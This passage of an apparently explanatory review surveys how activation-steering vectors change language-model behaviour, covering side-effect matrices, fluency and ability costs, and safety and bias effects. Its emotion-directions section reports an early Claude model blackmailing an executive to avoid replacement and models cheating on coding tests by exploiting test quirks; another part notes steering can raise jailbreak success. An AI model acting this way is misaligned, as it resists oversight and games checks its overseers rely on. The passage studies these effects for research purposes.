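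The prompting baseline should get as much effort as the slider. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes a full instruction for each concept, while Braun and colleagues mostly added a short phrase to the request for a summary. In Clark's honesty test, an engineered prompt scored nearly three times as high as a simple one. Testing the prompt and the slider together also helps in deciding whether to use the slider, since a slider that performs worse than a good prompt may still improve the results when combined with it.

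A second judge, preferably from another model family, can show whether results depend on one model's habits. This matters in AxBench because GPT-4o-mini writes the positive training examples and the baseline prompts, and also scores the replies. Human ratings also help. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish bachelor students, who tended to be more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some scores, but they found no clear evidence that the judge favoured particular methods. Two judges can still make the same mistake, especially if both give high scores for any mention of the concept, so someone should read a sample of the replies.

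## Mapping the effect of one slider on other behaviours

A formality slider that passes every test of formality may also make replies longer or more cautious, and a researcher who scores only formality will miss this. Most studies check a few side effects that the researchers thought of in advance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead measured how each slider in a large set changes every behaviour in the set. They put the results in a cross-effect matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the effect of slider i on behaviour j.

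### Building the matrix

Ong and colleagues built a matrix for each of three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each matrix covers 67 behaviours, including empathy, humour, thoroughness, strictness in refusing and a tendency to write tests for code.

1. For each behaviour, they compute a difference of means from about 50 contrast pairs. All the sliders for a model act at the same middle layer.
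2. They choose 16 prompts from each of six sets: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The variety is necessary because a behaviour can change only where it has a chance to appear. "Book me a flight" gives a model no reason to refuse, for instance.
3. For each slider, they find the widest range of strengths in which every sampled reply stays coherent. Perplexity may rise by at most 20%, and the text may not repeat itself too much. They then take five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generate four replies to each prompt at each strength.
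4. A judge, Gemma-4-31B, scores every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities, so if the judge gives "2" a probability of 70% and "3" a probability of 30%, the score is 2.3.
5. For each prompt, they fit a straight line to the score as a function of strength. The average of the 96 slopes is the entry in the matrix.

With 67 sliders, 96 prompts and 20 replies per prompt, this takes about 128,000 replies per model and more than eight million scores.

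Suppose that on one prompt, the average scores for empathy are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 at formality strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The slope is

Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)² = (−3.6 − 1.9 + 0 + 2.1 + 4.4) / 10 = 0.1

where s is the score and ᾱ is the average strength, here zero. The range is 4 units wide, so moving the slider from one end to the other changes empathy by 0.4 points. Ong and colleagues report effects in this form because the coherent range differs between sliders, so a slope of 0.1 can mean a large change for one slider and a small change for another.

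Some entries will differ from zero by chance. If the 96 slopes average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/√96 = 0.031 and the average is 3.3 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a result that extreme about 0.15% of the time. That would be convincing if it were the only test, but each matrix involves more than 3,000 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 170 entries would look significant even if no slider had any side effects.

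Ong and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and keeps that entry and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the entries kept should be false alarms. On Gemma-3-4B it kept 1,124 of 3,432 entries, so around 56 of those could be false alarms.

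Some sliders didn't change the behaviour they were meant to control. Ong and colleagues dropped these sliders from the rows, which left 52, 52 and 47 for the three models. They kept those behaviours as columns, because a behaviour may still change as a side effect of another slider even if its own doesn't work.

### Many effects, one main pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the tested entries were significant, or about 22 to 33 side effects per slider. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but that control covered only six cells and one random seed.

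A change of 0.2 points is hard to notice in a single reply, but some effects were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, the slider for clear explanations of policies raised initiative by 1.09 points, and the slider for minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. Sliders also differed in how many other behaviours they changed. On the same model, the initiative slider changed 36, while the slider for detecting harmful intent changed 9.

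The pattern of effects is fairly reproducible. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from each half of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86. It is less certain that the columns measure the behaviours they are named after. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, but one of the researchers also rated 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's draft ratings, without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher's ratings met the preset standard for agreement with the judge on only four of the 15.

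A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It assigns one number to each slider and one to each behaviour, and the predicted effect of a slider on a behaviour is the product of their numbers. Suppose the numbers are 2 for the initiative slider, −2 for the minimal-answer slider, 0.4 for the use of examples and −0.3 for punchy writing. Then the initiative slider raises the use of examples by 0.8 and lowers punchiness by 0.6, and the minimal-answer slider does the reverse. The pattern runs from elaborate replies, with explanations, examples and unrequested suggestions, to terse ones.

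Longer replies could produce such a pattern if the judge gave them higher scores on many behaviours, but the pattern remained after Ong and colleagues corrected the scores for reply length. A slider's number in the pattern still has a correlation of 0.93 or 0.94 with its effect on length. Counting words at a few strengths is therefore a quick way to estimate how strongly a new slider will push a model towards elaborate replies.

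Large effects dominate the variance, so the 64% overstates how much of a typical entry the pattern explains. For about half of the significant effects, most of the effect remains after subtracting the pattern. On the Gemma models, the same is true of most of the effects on safety behaviours, so a slider that leaves length unchanged could still affect refusals.

### Why cosine similarity misses so much

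The cosine similarity between two directions exactly predicts how a slider changes the readings at the layer where its vector is added. The matrix measures changes in the generated text, so cosine similarity may not predict the side effects it records.

Side effects aren't symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer covers its own limits, while an answer full of caveats has less room for the subject. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Most of these opposite-sign pairs, including all 39 on Gemma-3-4B, also passed a stricter test of both effects together.

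Cosine similarity is the same whichever direction comes first:

cos(v₁, v₂) = cos(v₂, v₁)

Any symmetric measure of how two sliders are related gives the same prediction for the effect of each on the other, even when those effects differ. If thoroughness raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.3 and uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.1, the best single prediction is +0.1, which is too low for the first effect and has the wrong sign for the second.

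The elaboration pattern probably doesn't cause these opposite signs. If the two sliders' numbers are a₁ and a₂ and their behaviours' numbers are b₁ and b₂, the two side effects are a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. Their product equals (a₁b₁)(a₂b₂), the product of the sliders' effects on their own behaviours. If the pattern moves both behaviours the intended way, that product is positive, so the side effects must have the same sign.

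Ong and colleagues tested cosine similarity as a predictor by leaving out one behaviour at a time, fitting a line to the remaining entries and predicting the missing ones. Plain cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance on the three models. The best of several variants explained 23%, but which variant was best differed between models, so a researcher would need the measured matrix to know which to use.

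Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. They calculate that the part of the matrix that reverses sign when the two behaviours swap roles makes up 35% to 41% of its total squared size. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore capture around 60%, far more than any cosine variant did. The non-linear later layers probably account for much of the rest of the failure.

The disagreement matters most for refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors pointing against a model's refusal direction make attacks on it more successful. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a slider's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. Both results could be right, since the first paper's result concerns attacks designed to get past refusals, while Ong and colleagues' concerns ordinary borderline requests. Either way, a low cosine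 with the refusal direction is poor evidence that a slider is safe.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Measuring a whole matrix takes a lot of compute, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict a new slider's row without running the slider. Their method treats the steered behaviour differently from the affected one and has two parts, both fitted to between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies.

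The first part is a linear probe for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the activations four or five layers above the slider. The second is a matrix W, the propagation map, which predicts the activations at that higher layer from those at the slider's layer. If vᵢ is the slider's direction and rⱼ is the probe for the other behaviour, the forecast is

effect of i on j ∝ (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

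Wvᵢ estimates what the added vector will look like by the time it reaches the probe.

Suppose thoroughness has the direction (1, 0) and the probe (1, 0), while uncertainty disclosure has the direction (0, 1) and the probe (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions is zero. If W maps (1, 0) to (1, 0.4) and (0, 1) to (−0.3, 1), the method predicts that the thoroughness slider changes uncertainty disclosure by 0.4 and the uncertainty slider changes thoroughness by −0.3. Cosine similarity cannot predict these opposite signs because it has the same value whichever slider is moved.

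The next table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for sliders left out of the fitting. It covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could detect reliably.

| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine, corrected for a shared tilt | Directions | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
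| Probe without the map | Unsteered replies | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Map and probe | Unsteered replies | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Average effect on each behaviour | A measured matrix | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Row of the most similar slider | A measured matrix | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | – | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast beats the other methods that don't need a measured matrix, but it is far below the limit. It correctly predicts which of two behaviours will have the higher signed change in 58% to 62% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Including behaviours that the probes detect poorly lowered the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.30.

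Someone who already has a measured matrix can better predict a new slider's side effects by finding the measured slider whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to the new one and copying its row. Cosine similarity is therefore quite useful for finding a slider with similar overall side effects, even though it is a poor guide to whether formality will affect empathy.

For their main result, Ong and colleagues took the tenth of entries with the largest predicted effects and checked whether each behaviour went up or down as predicted. The forecast was right for 68%, 78% and 71% of them on the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the entries it flagged, and in a matched comparison the differences between the two methods were small enough to be due to chance. The forecast has clearer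 advantages in ranking effects and in covering behaviours that have a probe but no working slider, and so no reliable direction to compare.

The forecast also misses most of the large effects. The tenth it flagged contained only 18% to 23% of the effects in the actual largest tenth, although it predicted the sign correctly for at least 90% of those. The size of an effect depends mostly on which behaviour is affected. Some behaviours move under almost any slider, so choosing the behaviours that moved most under earlier sliders is a better way to find large effects. Among five behaviours chosen this way, 42% to 54% of the effects were in the largest tenth, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast.

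Most of the forecasting error seems to come from the probes. Ong and colleagues ran the sliders and gave the probes the actual change in activations instead of the map's estimate. The correlation clearly improved only on Gemma-3-12B. When they refitted the probes to the effects of other sliders, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. As with sliders built from probes, the likely cause is that a probe also picks up cues that merely accompany a behaviour.

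The forecast could help someone testing a new slider decide which behaviours to measure first, but it can't justify leaving any out. A short list of behaviours that usually change, plus any where a change would be harmful, is probably a better starting point.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The matrix describes features of single replies, such as their use of examples. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments in which emotion sliders changed what a model did in a longer task. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded the model's activations on those stories to get a direction for each word.

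In a test on text that didn't name an emotion, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. The model's activation along the "afraid" direction rose as the dose became more dangerous, and its activation along the "calm" direction fell. When the model chose between tasks, adding a direction for a positive emotion while it read an option made it more likely to prefer that option.

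In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" direction raised that rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Reducing "nervous" also raised it. (The released version rarely blackmails anyone in this test.)

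The second test used programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly, such as summing a list in an impossibly short time. The model could pass their tests only by exploiting a quirk in them. Again, the "desperate" direction made cheating more common and the "calm" direction made it less common.

These experiments expose two weaknesses in the usual ways of measuring side effects. One is that a straight line fitted to the scores can miss an effect that reverses as strength increases. Moderate amounts of "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. If blackmail scores at five evenly spaced strengths were 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the slope would be zero. Ong and colleagues found only mild curvature, but they tested behaviours that are easier to grade, over narrow ranges of strength.

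The other weakness is that a model's tone can be a poor guide to its behaviour. When the researchers turned "calm" down, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they turned "desperate" up, cheating increased just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. A judge who scored only how desperate the text sounded could have reported no change. A cross-effect matrix can also miss changes, because it includes only the behaviours that somebody thought to list.

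### When a linked change is a defect

Whether a side effect counts as a fault depends on what the slider's label implies it will change. Desperate people in stories often take risks and break rules, so a direction learned from those stories would hardly capture "desperate" fully if it changed only the vocabulary. The rise in cheating is arguably part of the concept. The increase in blackmail when "nervous" is lowered may follow just as naturally, since nervousness can hold people back. But it would be a serious defect if a developer were using the slider to control tone, for example to make an assistant sound more confident.

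Some links between behaviours hold by definition. For example, a reply that gives only the minimum can't also be full of unrequested suggestions. To check whether such pairs explained their results, Ong and colleagues identified pairs of behaviours that almost never appeared together in ordinary replies. These pairs made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs, so most side effects have some other cause.

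Other links exist only because of the text a model was trained on. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links on purpose in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about a fictional character called Ducky, mixed with ordinary web text. Ducky explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. After this training, the model showed neither behaviour by default. The researchers then built a slider for the duck style. When they turned it up, the model discouraged human friendships in up to 70% of its answers at some layers and strengths. The same kind of slider had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

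An overlap between the two directions could have caused this, so Hahm and colleagues orthogonalised the duck direction against the one for discouraging friendships, but the unwanted behaviour still reached 60%. These are the highest rates from a search over many settings, each with what seems to be only about ten answers, so the exact figures mean little. Still, two other invented characters gave similar results. Orthogonalising a slider doesn't reliably remove a link that later layers recreate.

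Comparing the slider with a prompt can help locate the cause of a side effect. If the slider makes the model attack the reader's friendships but a written request for the duck style doesn't, the direction has probably picked up something extra, and better-matched training texts may fix it. Here, prompts for the duck style also produced the unwanted behaviour, in 45% of answers, so the link was in the model. Considering how a human writer would make the same change could also show whether the side effect is a natural part of it. A person who makes an answer terser will almost inevitably drop some examples. Rewriting a physics answer in the voice of a rubber duck gives a person no reason to attack the reader's friendships.

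A link between two behaviours is harder to remove from the model than from the direction. Hahm and colleagues trained the Ducky model to stop discouraging friendships, and the behaviour no longer appeared when they later fine-tuned the model on the duck style alone. But they had to know which behaviour to look for. In another experiment, they added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning on the duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had mentioned ducks and whisky together.

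## What a slider costs in fluency, ability and safety

At a high enough strength, nearly every slider causes broken sentences, wrong answers or weaker safeguards. These are harder to accept than a side effect a user may not mind, such as a formality slider adding a few examples to each reply. Anyone choosing between methods therefore needs to know how much of this damage each one causes for the same amount of the intended effect.

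### Comparing curves instead of single settings

Suppose slider A raises formality by 0.4 points and lowers accuracy by 1 point at its low setting. At its high setting, it raises formality by 1.0 and lowers accuracy by 12. Slider B raises formality by 0.6 and lowers accuracy by 4 at its low setting, and its high setting raises formality by 1.0 and lowers accuracy by 7. At the low settings, A seems to do almost no harm, but B is the better choice for someone who wants the full 1.0. Researchers who report only one strength per slider can make either one look better.

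It is safer to plot the degradation in fluency, ability or safety against the intended effect, with one point for each strength. Plotting degradation against strength doesn't work across methods, because their strengths have different units. One point dominates another if it has a larger effect and less degradation. Neither low setting in the example dominates the other, since B's has a larger effect but also more degradation.

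*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) shows that a steering vector's effect on ability depends heavily on its strength, so testing at only one strength can mislead. At steering scales below 50, every method tested kept scores close to normal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores fell sharply between 50 and 150 and approached zero at higher scales. Guessing would score about 25%, so the models had presumably stopped giving valid answers by then.

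### How SteerScope measures cost

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, a benchmark that plots these curves for 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. The paper tests the 2B and 9B chat versions of Gemma 2 on 500 AxBench concepts, with 72 contrast pairs per concept, and uses 50 of those concepts for the slower tests.

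SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures the intended effect, using a judge's score from 0 to 2 for how clearly a reply expresses the concept. Another measures how well the effect carries over to other languages, and two measure how much a method depends on its training data. The other 11 measure side effects on fluency, relevance to the request, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, ability to follow precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

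To combine the eleven, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

composite cost = (1/11) Σⱼ (score without steering − score with steering) / range

They reverse the sign for metrics on which a lower score is better. If a slider lowers fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 on the 0-to-2 scale, the loss is 0.4/2 = 0.20. If it also lowers general-knowledge accuracy from 70% to 62% and changes nothing else, the composite is (0.20 + 0.08)/11 = 0.025. A composite of 0.12 is therefore a large loss, equivalent to 12% of the range on every metric. But improvements cancel losses, so the composite can be near zero even when individual metrics have changed.

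### Prompting against the best sliders

On each model, any activation method that had a larger effect than prompting also had a larger composite cost. The strongest competitor to prompting was A-PSR, the version of Prompt Steering Replacement that acts at every layer. At the strength with the best AxBench score, A-PSR raised the concept score over no steering by 1.20 points on the 2B model, with a composite cost of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the 9B model, with a composite cost of 0.12.

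Losses in fluency, ability and safety generally grew with the slider's effect, and trained methods had a better trade-off between the two than directions computed directly from activations. A few sliders slightly improved other abilities at low strengths. On the 2B model, some of the gains in general knowledge disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, so a small change to the activations wasn't enough by itself to produce those gains.

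They also tested whether steering works in other languages by fixing one strength per method and comparing replies to English prompts with replies to the same prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives changes from the unsteered 2B model on scales from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the English improvement in AxBench's combined score that remained in the other languages.

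| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 46% |

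With all four methods, the concept appeared about as strongly in the other languages as in English. But with RePS and the difference of means, fluency losses were more than twice as large as in English. A developer who checked only whether the concept appeared would miss this.

On the 9B model, A-PSR kept 96% of its English improvement and prompting kept 95%, so steering doesn't inherently transfer poorly. The difference of means kept 88% and RePS 76%. A weak method can still keep a high percentage because its English improvement is small. A linear probe kept 123%, but its improvement was only 0.21 in English and rose to 0.26.

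### How far the comparison can be trusted

A-PSR has a larger effect than prompting but also degrades the model more, so the finding doesn't mean that prompting is better than every slider at every setting. Someone who wants more of a concept than the prompt produces could reasonably choose A-PSR and accept the degradation.

Weighting the eleven side effects equally makes little difference to the comparison. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often another method dominated prompting. This happened in less than 0.2% of draws when all weightings were equally likely, but in 11% of draws for the 2B model and 8% for the 9B model when most of the weight fell on a few metrics. The individual metrics are therefore more useful to someone who cares about only one or two abilities.

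The choice of layer is a bigger concern. All the single-layer methods acted at layer 20, which is 77% of the way up the 2B model and 48% of the way up the 9B model. In earlier tests by Wu and colleagues, RePS did clearly better at layer 10 of the 2B model than at layer 20, so SteerScope probably understates what RePS can do on that model. A-PSR doesn't have this limitation. Each point on a curve also uses the same strength for all concepts, whereas AxBench chose a strength for each concept, so a carefully tuned slider might do less harm to fluency, ability and safety.

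Yang and colleagues chose the strength for the language test using the same English prompts on which they evaluated the methods. This can slightly inflate the scores of methods with an adjustable strength, but not those of prompting, which has none, so the bias works against their main conclusion. The curves cover every strength they tried, so this choice doesn't affect them.

Other features of the test may favour prompting. Five of the eleven side effects are scored from the probabilities of the answer options, without the model writing any text. A prompt asking for content about gambling probably has little effect there, but a slider still changes the activations. Prompting also needs no training examples. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR improved the AxBench score by 0.63 on the 2B model and 0.91 on the 9B model, compared with 0.79 and 1.06 for prompting.

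GPT-4o-mini gave the concept, relevance and fluency scores. In a check for AxBench, its scores correlated at 0.58 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between human raters. That supports using it for averages over many replies, but neither correlation is high. The models date from 2024, so it is unclear how newer and much larger models would compare.

Prompting lacks a continuous setting. A writer can ask for "slightly" or "very" formal text but can't ask for a setting 10% higher and expect a matching change. Rewording a prompt does provide coarse control. On the 9B model, an instruction to include the concept even when it made no sense raised the concept score by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41 on the same English prompts, but it lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR. Someone who needs many intermediate settings may reasonably accept somewhat larger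 side effects to get a slider.

### When style changes make the answers wrong

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured losses from Auto Steer, a tool for ordinary users made by the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a written request such as "be funny", generates contrasting examples, and uses a sparse autoencoder to choose several directions and their strengths. The team tried 14 requests on 171 MMLU questions, asking the models to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

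| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

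The losses varied greatly between requests. On the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% when Auto Steer made the replies concise, 32.2% when it made them humorous, and 24.7%, about the level of random guessing, when it made them educational and accessible. The team marked some replies wrong because they weren't in the required format, so the errors don't all reflect lost knowledge.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the damage came from how Auto Steer changes activations, because a prompt asking for the same behaviour did no harm. But the prompt hardly changed the behaviour, especially on the 70B model, so they didn't compare the damage from the two methods at an equal effect. They also tested only the strengths that Auto Steer chose, so their results don't show how much damage weaker steering would do. On the 8B model, Auto Steer was a poor choice on its own, since adding a prompt gave more of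 the behaviour, more coherent text and higher accuracy.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar gap, with coherence averaging 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Steering roughly matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits, but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires factual knowledge.

A limit on losses protects only the abilities that the researcher measures. Raj chose his steering strengths under the 3-point budget, which covered only three multiple-choice tests, and then tried the same strengths on two other tasks. On average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points. With only 64 problems per setting, the fall in accuracy was clear in just 14 of 56 settings, but the average is large enough to worry about. Unlike the multiple-choice tests, the mathematics problems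 require a model to carry a calculation through several written steps, and steering can disrupt any of them.

Some free-text replies also failed to end within 4,096 tokens. Raj generated sets of three replies, one steered each way and one unsteered, and 12 of the 288 sets had at least one such reply. All 12 sets involved Llama 3.1.

### Side effects on safety

Sliders can also change behaviour that safety training was meant to control. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) examined nine areas: refusal, implicit bias, explicit bias, contradicting the supplied text, inventing facts, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered the first five and measured changes in all the others, using five methods and three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the methods remove a direction completely instead of adding an adjustable amount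 of it, so averages over all five methods are only a rough guide to sliders.

Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is

entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (score with steering − score without)² ]

where the sum covers the n datasets outside the area being steered. Squaring prevents improvements from cancelling losses, unlike in SteerScope's composite. If one score rises by 0.2 and another falls by 0.2, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 0.2. The measure therefore detects unwanted changes in general, not only harmful ones.

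Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% on the other models. The social tests covered flattery, favouring brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. The largest deterioration among a great many combinations was 76%.

Some side effects reversed between models. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B towards left-leaning political statements and Llama-3.1-8B towards right-leaning ones. When steering made models refuse less, it usually made them more sycophantic too, but its effects on moral judgement ranged from severe to negligible. A developer can't assume that side effects measured on one model will appear on another.

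Reasoning changed by less than 2%, which seems to contradict the large losses with Auto Steer. One likely reason for the difference is that Siu and colleagues rejected settings that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts, whereas Sprejer and colleagues used whatever settings the tool returned. The tasks also differed, since Auto Steer had to leave a whole written chain of reasoning intact.

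Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to get a single score, but this has the same weakness as testing a single strength. On two models, one method scored above 7 for reducing bias although it reduced it very little. For example, an effect of 0.04 with an entanglement of 0.005 gives a score of 8, but users probably wouldn't notice either change.

A safety test for a slider should include both ordinary requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), even when the slider's label has nothing to do with safety. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) studied steering meant to stop models refusing harmless requests. The steered models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became more vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that steering towards other behaviours can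 also make jailbreaks more or less successful.

### Steering against social bias

One early hope was that sliders could make models fairer. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet with directions like the Golden Gate Bridge one. *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a short summary, reports that the study covered 29 features related to social bias. A "neutrality" feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without harming the quality of the text. But Sprejer and colleagues describe unpredictable changes outside the target and a loss of coherence at extreme strengths.

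The later paper *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, used contrasting examples to compute eight steering vectors for biases such as those concerning age, gender and race. After tuning on one bias benchmark, BBQ, the vectors improved scores by 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third. The smaller gains on the other two suggest that some of the improvement was specific to BBQ's questions.

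In SteeringSafety, steering always closed less than 20% of the gap between a model's bias score and a perfect score. The models already scored well, which may have made further improvement difficult. On Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing implicit bias could make explicit bias worse, so a slider labelled "less biased" would need separate tests for each kind of bias.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Rotating activations may do less harm than adding a vector. *Angular Steering* tested rotations around a full circle in steps of 10 degrees and found that scores on a set of small benchmarks mostly held steady. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy over about a third of the circle, so a rotation slider still needs to be limited to angles that preserve accuracy.

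A more direct approach is to limit how much the slider changes predictions on unrelated prompts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z))

Here p(z) is the probability of token z without the slider and q(z) is its probability with it. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and the slider changes these to 70% and 30%, the KL divergence is 0.09. Researchers can add this divergence to a training loss as a penalty, or use it to reject settings after computing a direction.

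Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and strength with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering was more effective against hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter is fairly permissive, since it would allow the change from 50% to 70%. It also checks only the first token of each reply, so changes that build up over a paragraph could still pass.

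Raj tested whether disruption alone could explain a slider's effect. For each slider, he looked for random directions that changed predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, as measured by KL divergence. The sliders raised the average probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on new questions, while the random directions had almost no effect. The intended effect therefore isn't just a by-product of disruption, so it makes sense to look for directions that keep it and disrupt less.

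Another approach is to switch the slider on only for relevant prompts. The software compares the prompt's activations with a second vector, c, that represents a condition:

h' = h + αv if cos(h_prompt, c) > θ, and h' = h otherwise

Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering in place of the KL filter. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option and added little entanglement. With one method on Gemma-2-2B, it cut errors on passages containing contradictions by 54.5%. It did worse on bias because the bias prompts resembled ordinary instructions so closely that the condition often triggered steering when it shouldn't have.

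A condition prevents side effects only on prompts where it keeps the slider off, so it suits sliders meant for a narrow class of requests. It would do little to reduce the side effects of a formality slider, which is meant to affect every reply.

Rules that act on individual tokens depend on the right threshold. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) largely preserved Llama-3.3-70B's abilities when steering towards compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when steering towards honesty. Neutral text fell on the wrong side of the honesty threshold, so the method kept correcting tokens that needed no correction. Taking readings on ordinary text before setting the threshold would have revealed the problem.

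## Whether the label is true and people can use the slider

A slider can change the intended behaviour with tolerable side effects and still have a misleading name. When researchers call a slider interpretable, they may mean that it has a readable name, that a person can inspect what its direction is made of, or that a person can predict what moving it will do. A slider can have one of these properties without the others. If a slider labelled "formal" only lengthens sentences, its name is readable but false, but someone who has used it for ten minutes may still predict its effects fairly well.

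### A test for each meaning

To test a label, a researcher can generate replies to the same prompts at both ends of the slider and ask people who haven't been told the label to describe the main difference. Free descriptions are hard to score, so it helps to add a multiple-choice question with ten options, made up of the slider's label and nine alternatives, including likely confounds such as "longer" and "more enthusiastic". Guessing would then be right 10% of the time. Showing people the label and asking whether it fits is an easier test to pass, because someone who has just read the word "formal" will probably look for formality and find some.

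A researcher can test whether a list of a direction's parts is accurate by removing one part and checking that the matching effect disappears while the other effects remain.

To test whether people can predict a slider's effect, researchers can show them the label and a few examples, then ask which of two replies to a new prompt came from the higher setting. Someone guessing would get at least 15 of 20 right only about 2% of the time. Comparing this group with a second group that sees only the examples would show whether the label helps. Both groups could also predict what else the slider will change, such as length or warmth.

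### Human ratings of steered text

Published studies mostly use easier tests. In AxBench, the judge receives the concept's name and looks for that concept in the reply. Several studies with human raters also start from the intended concept.

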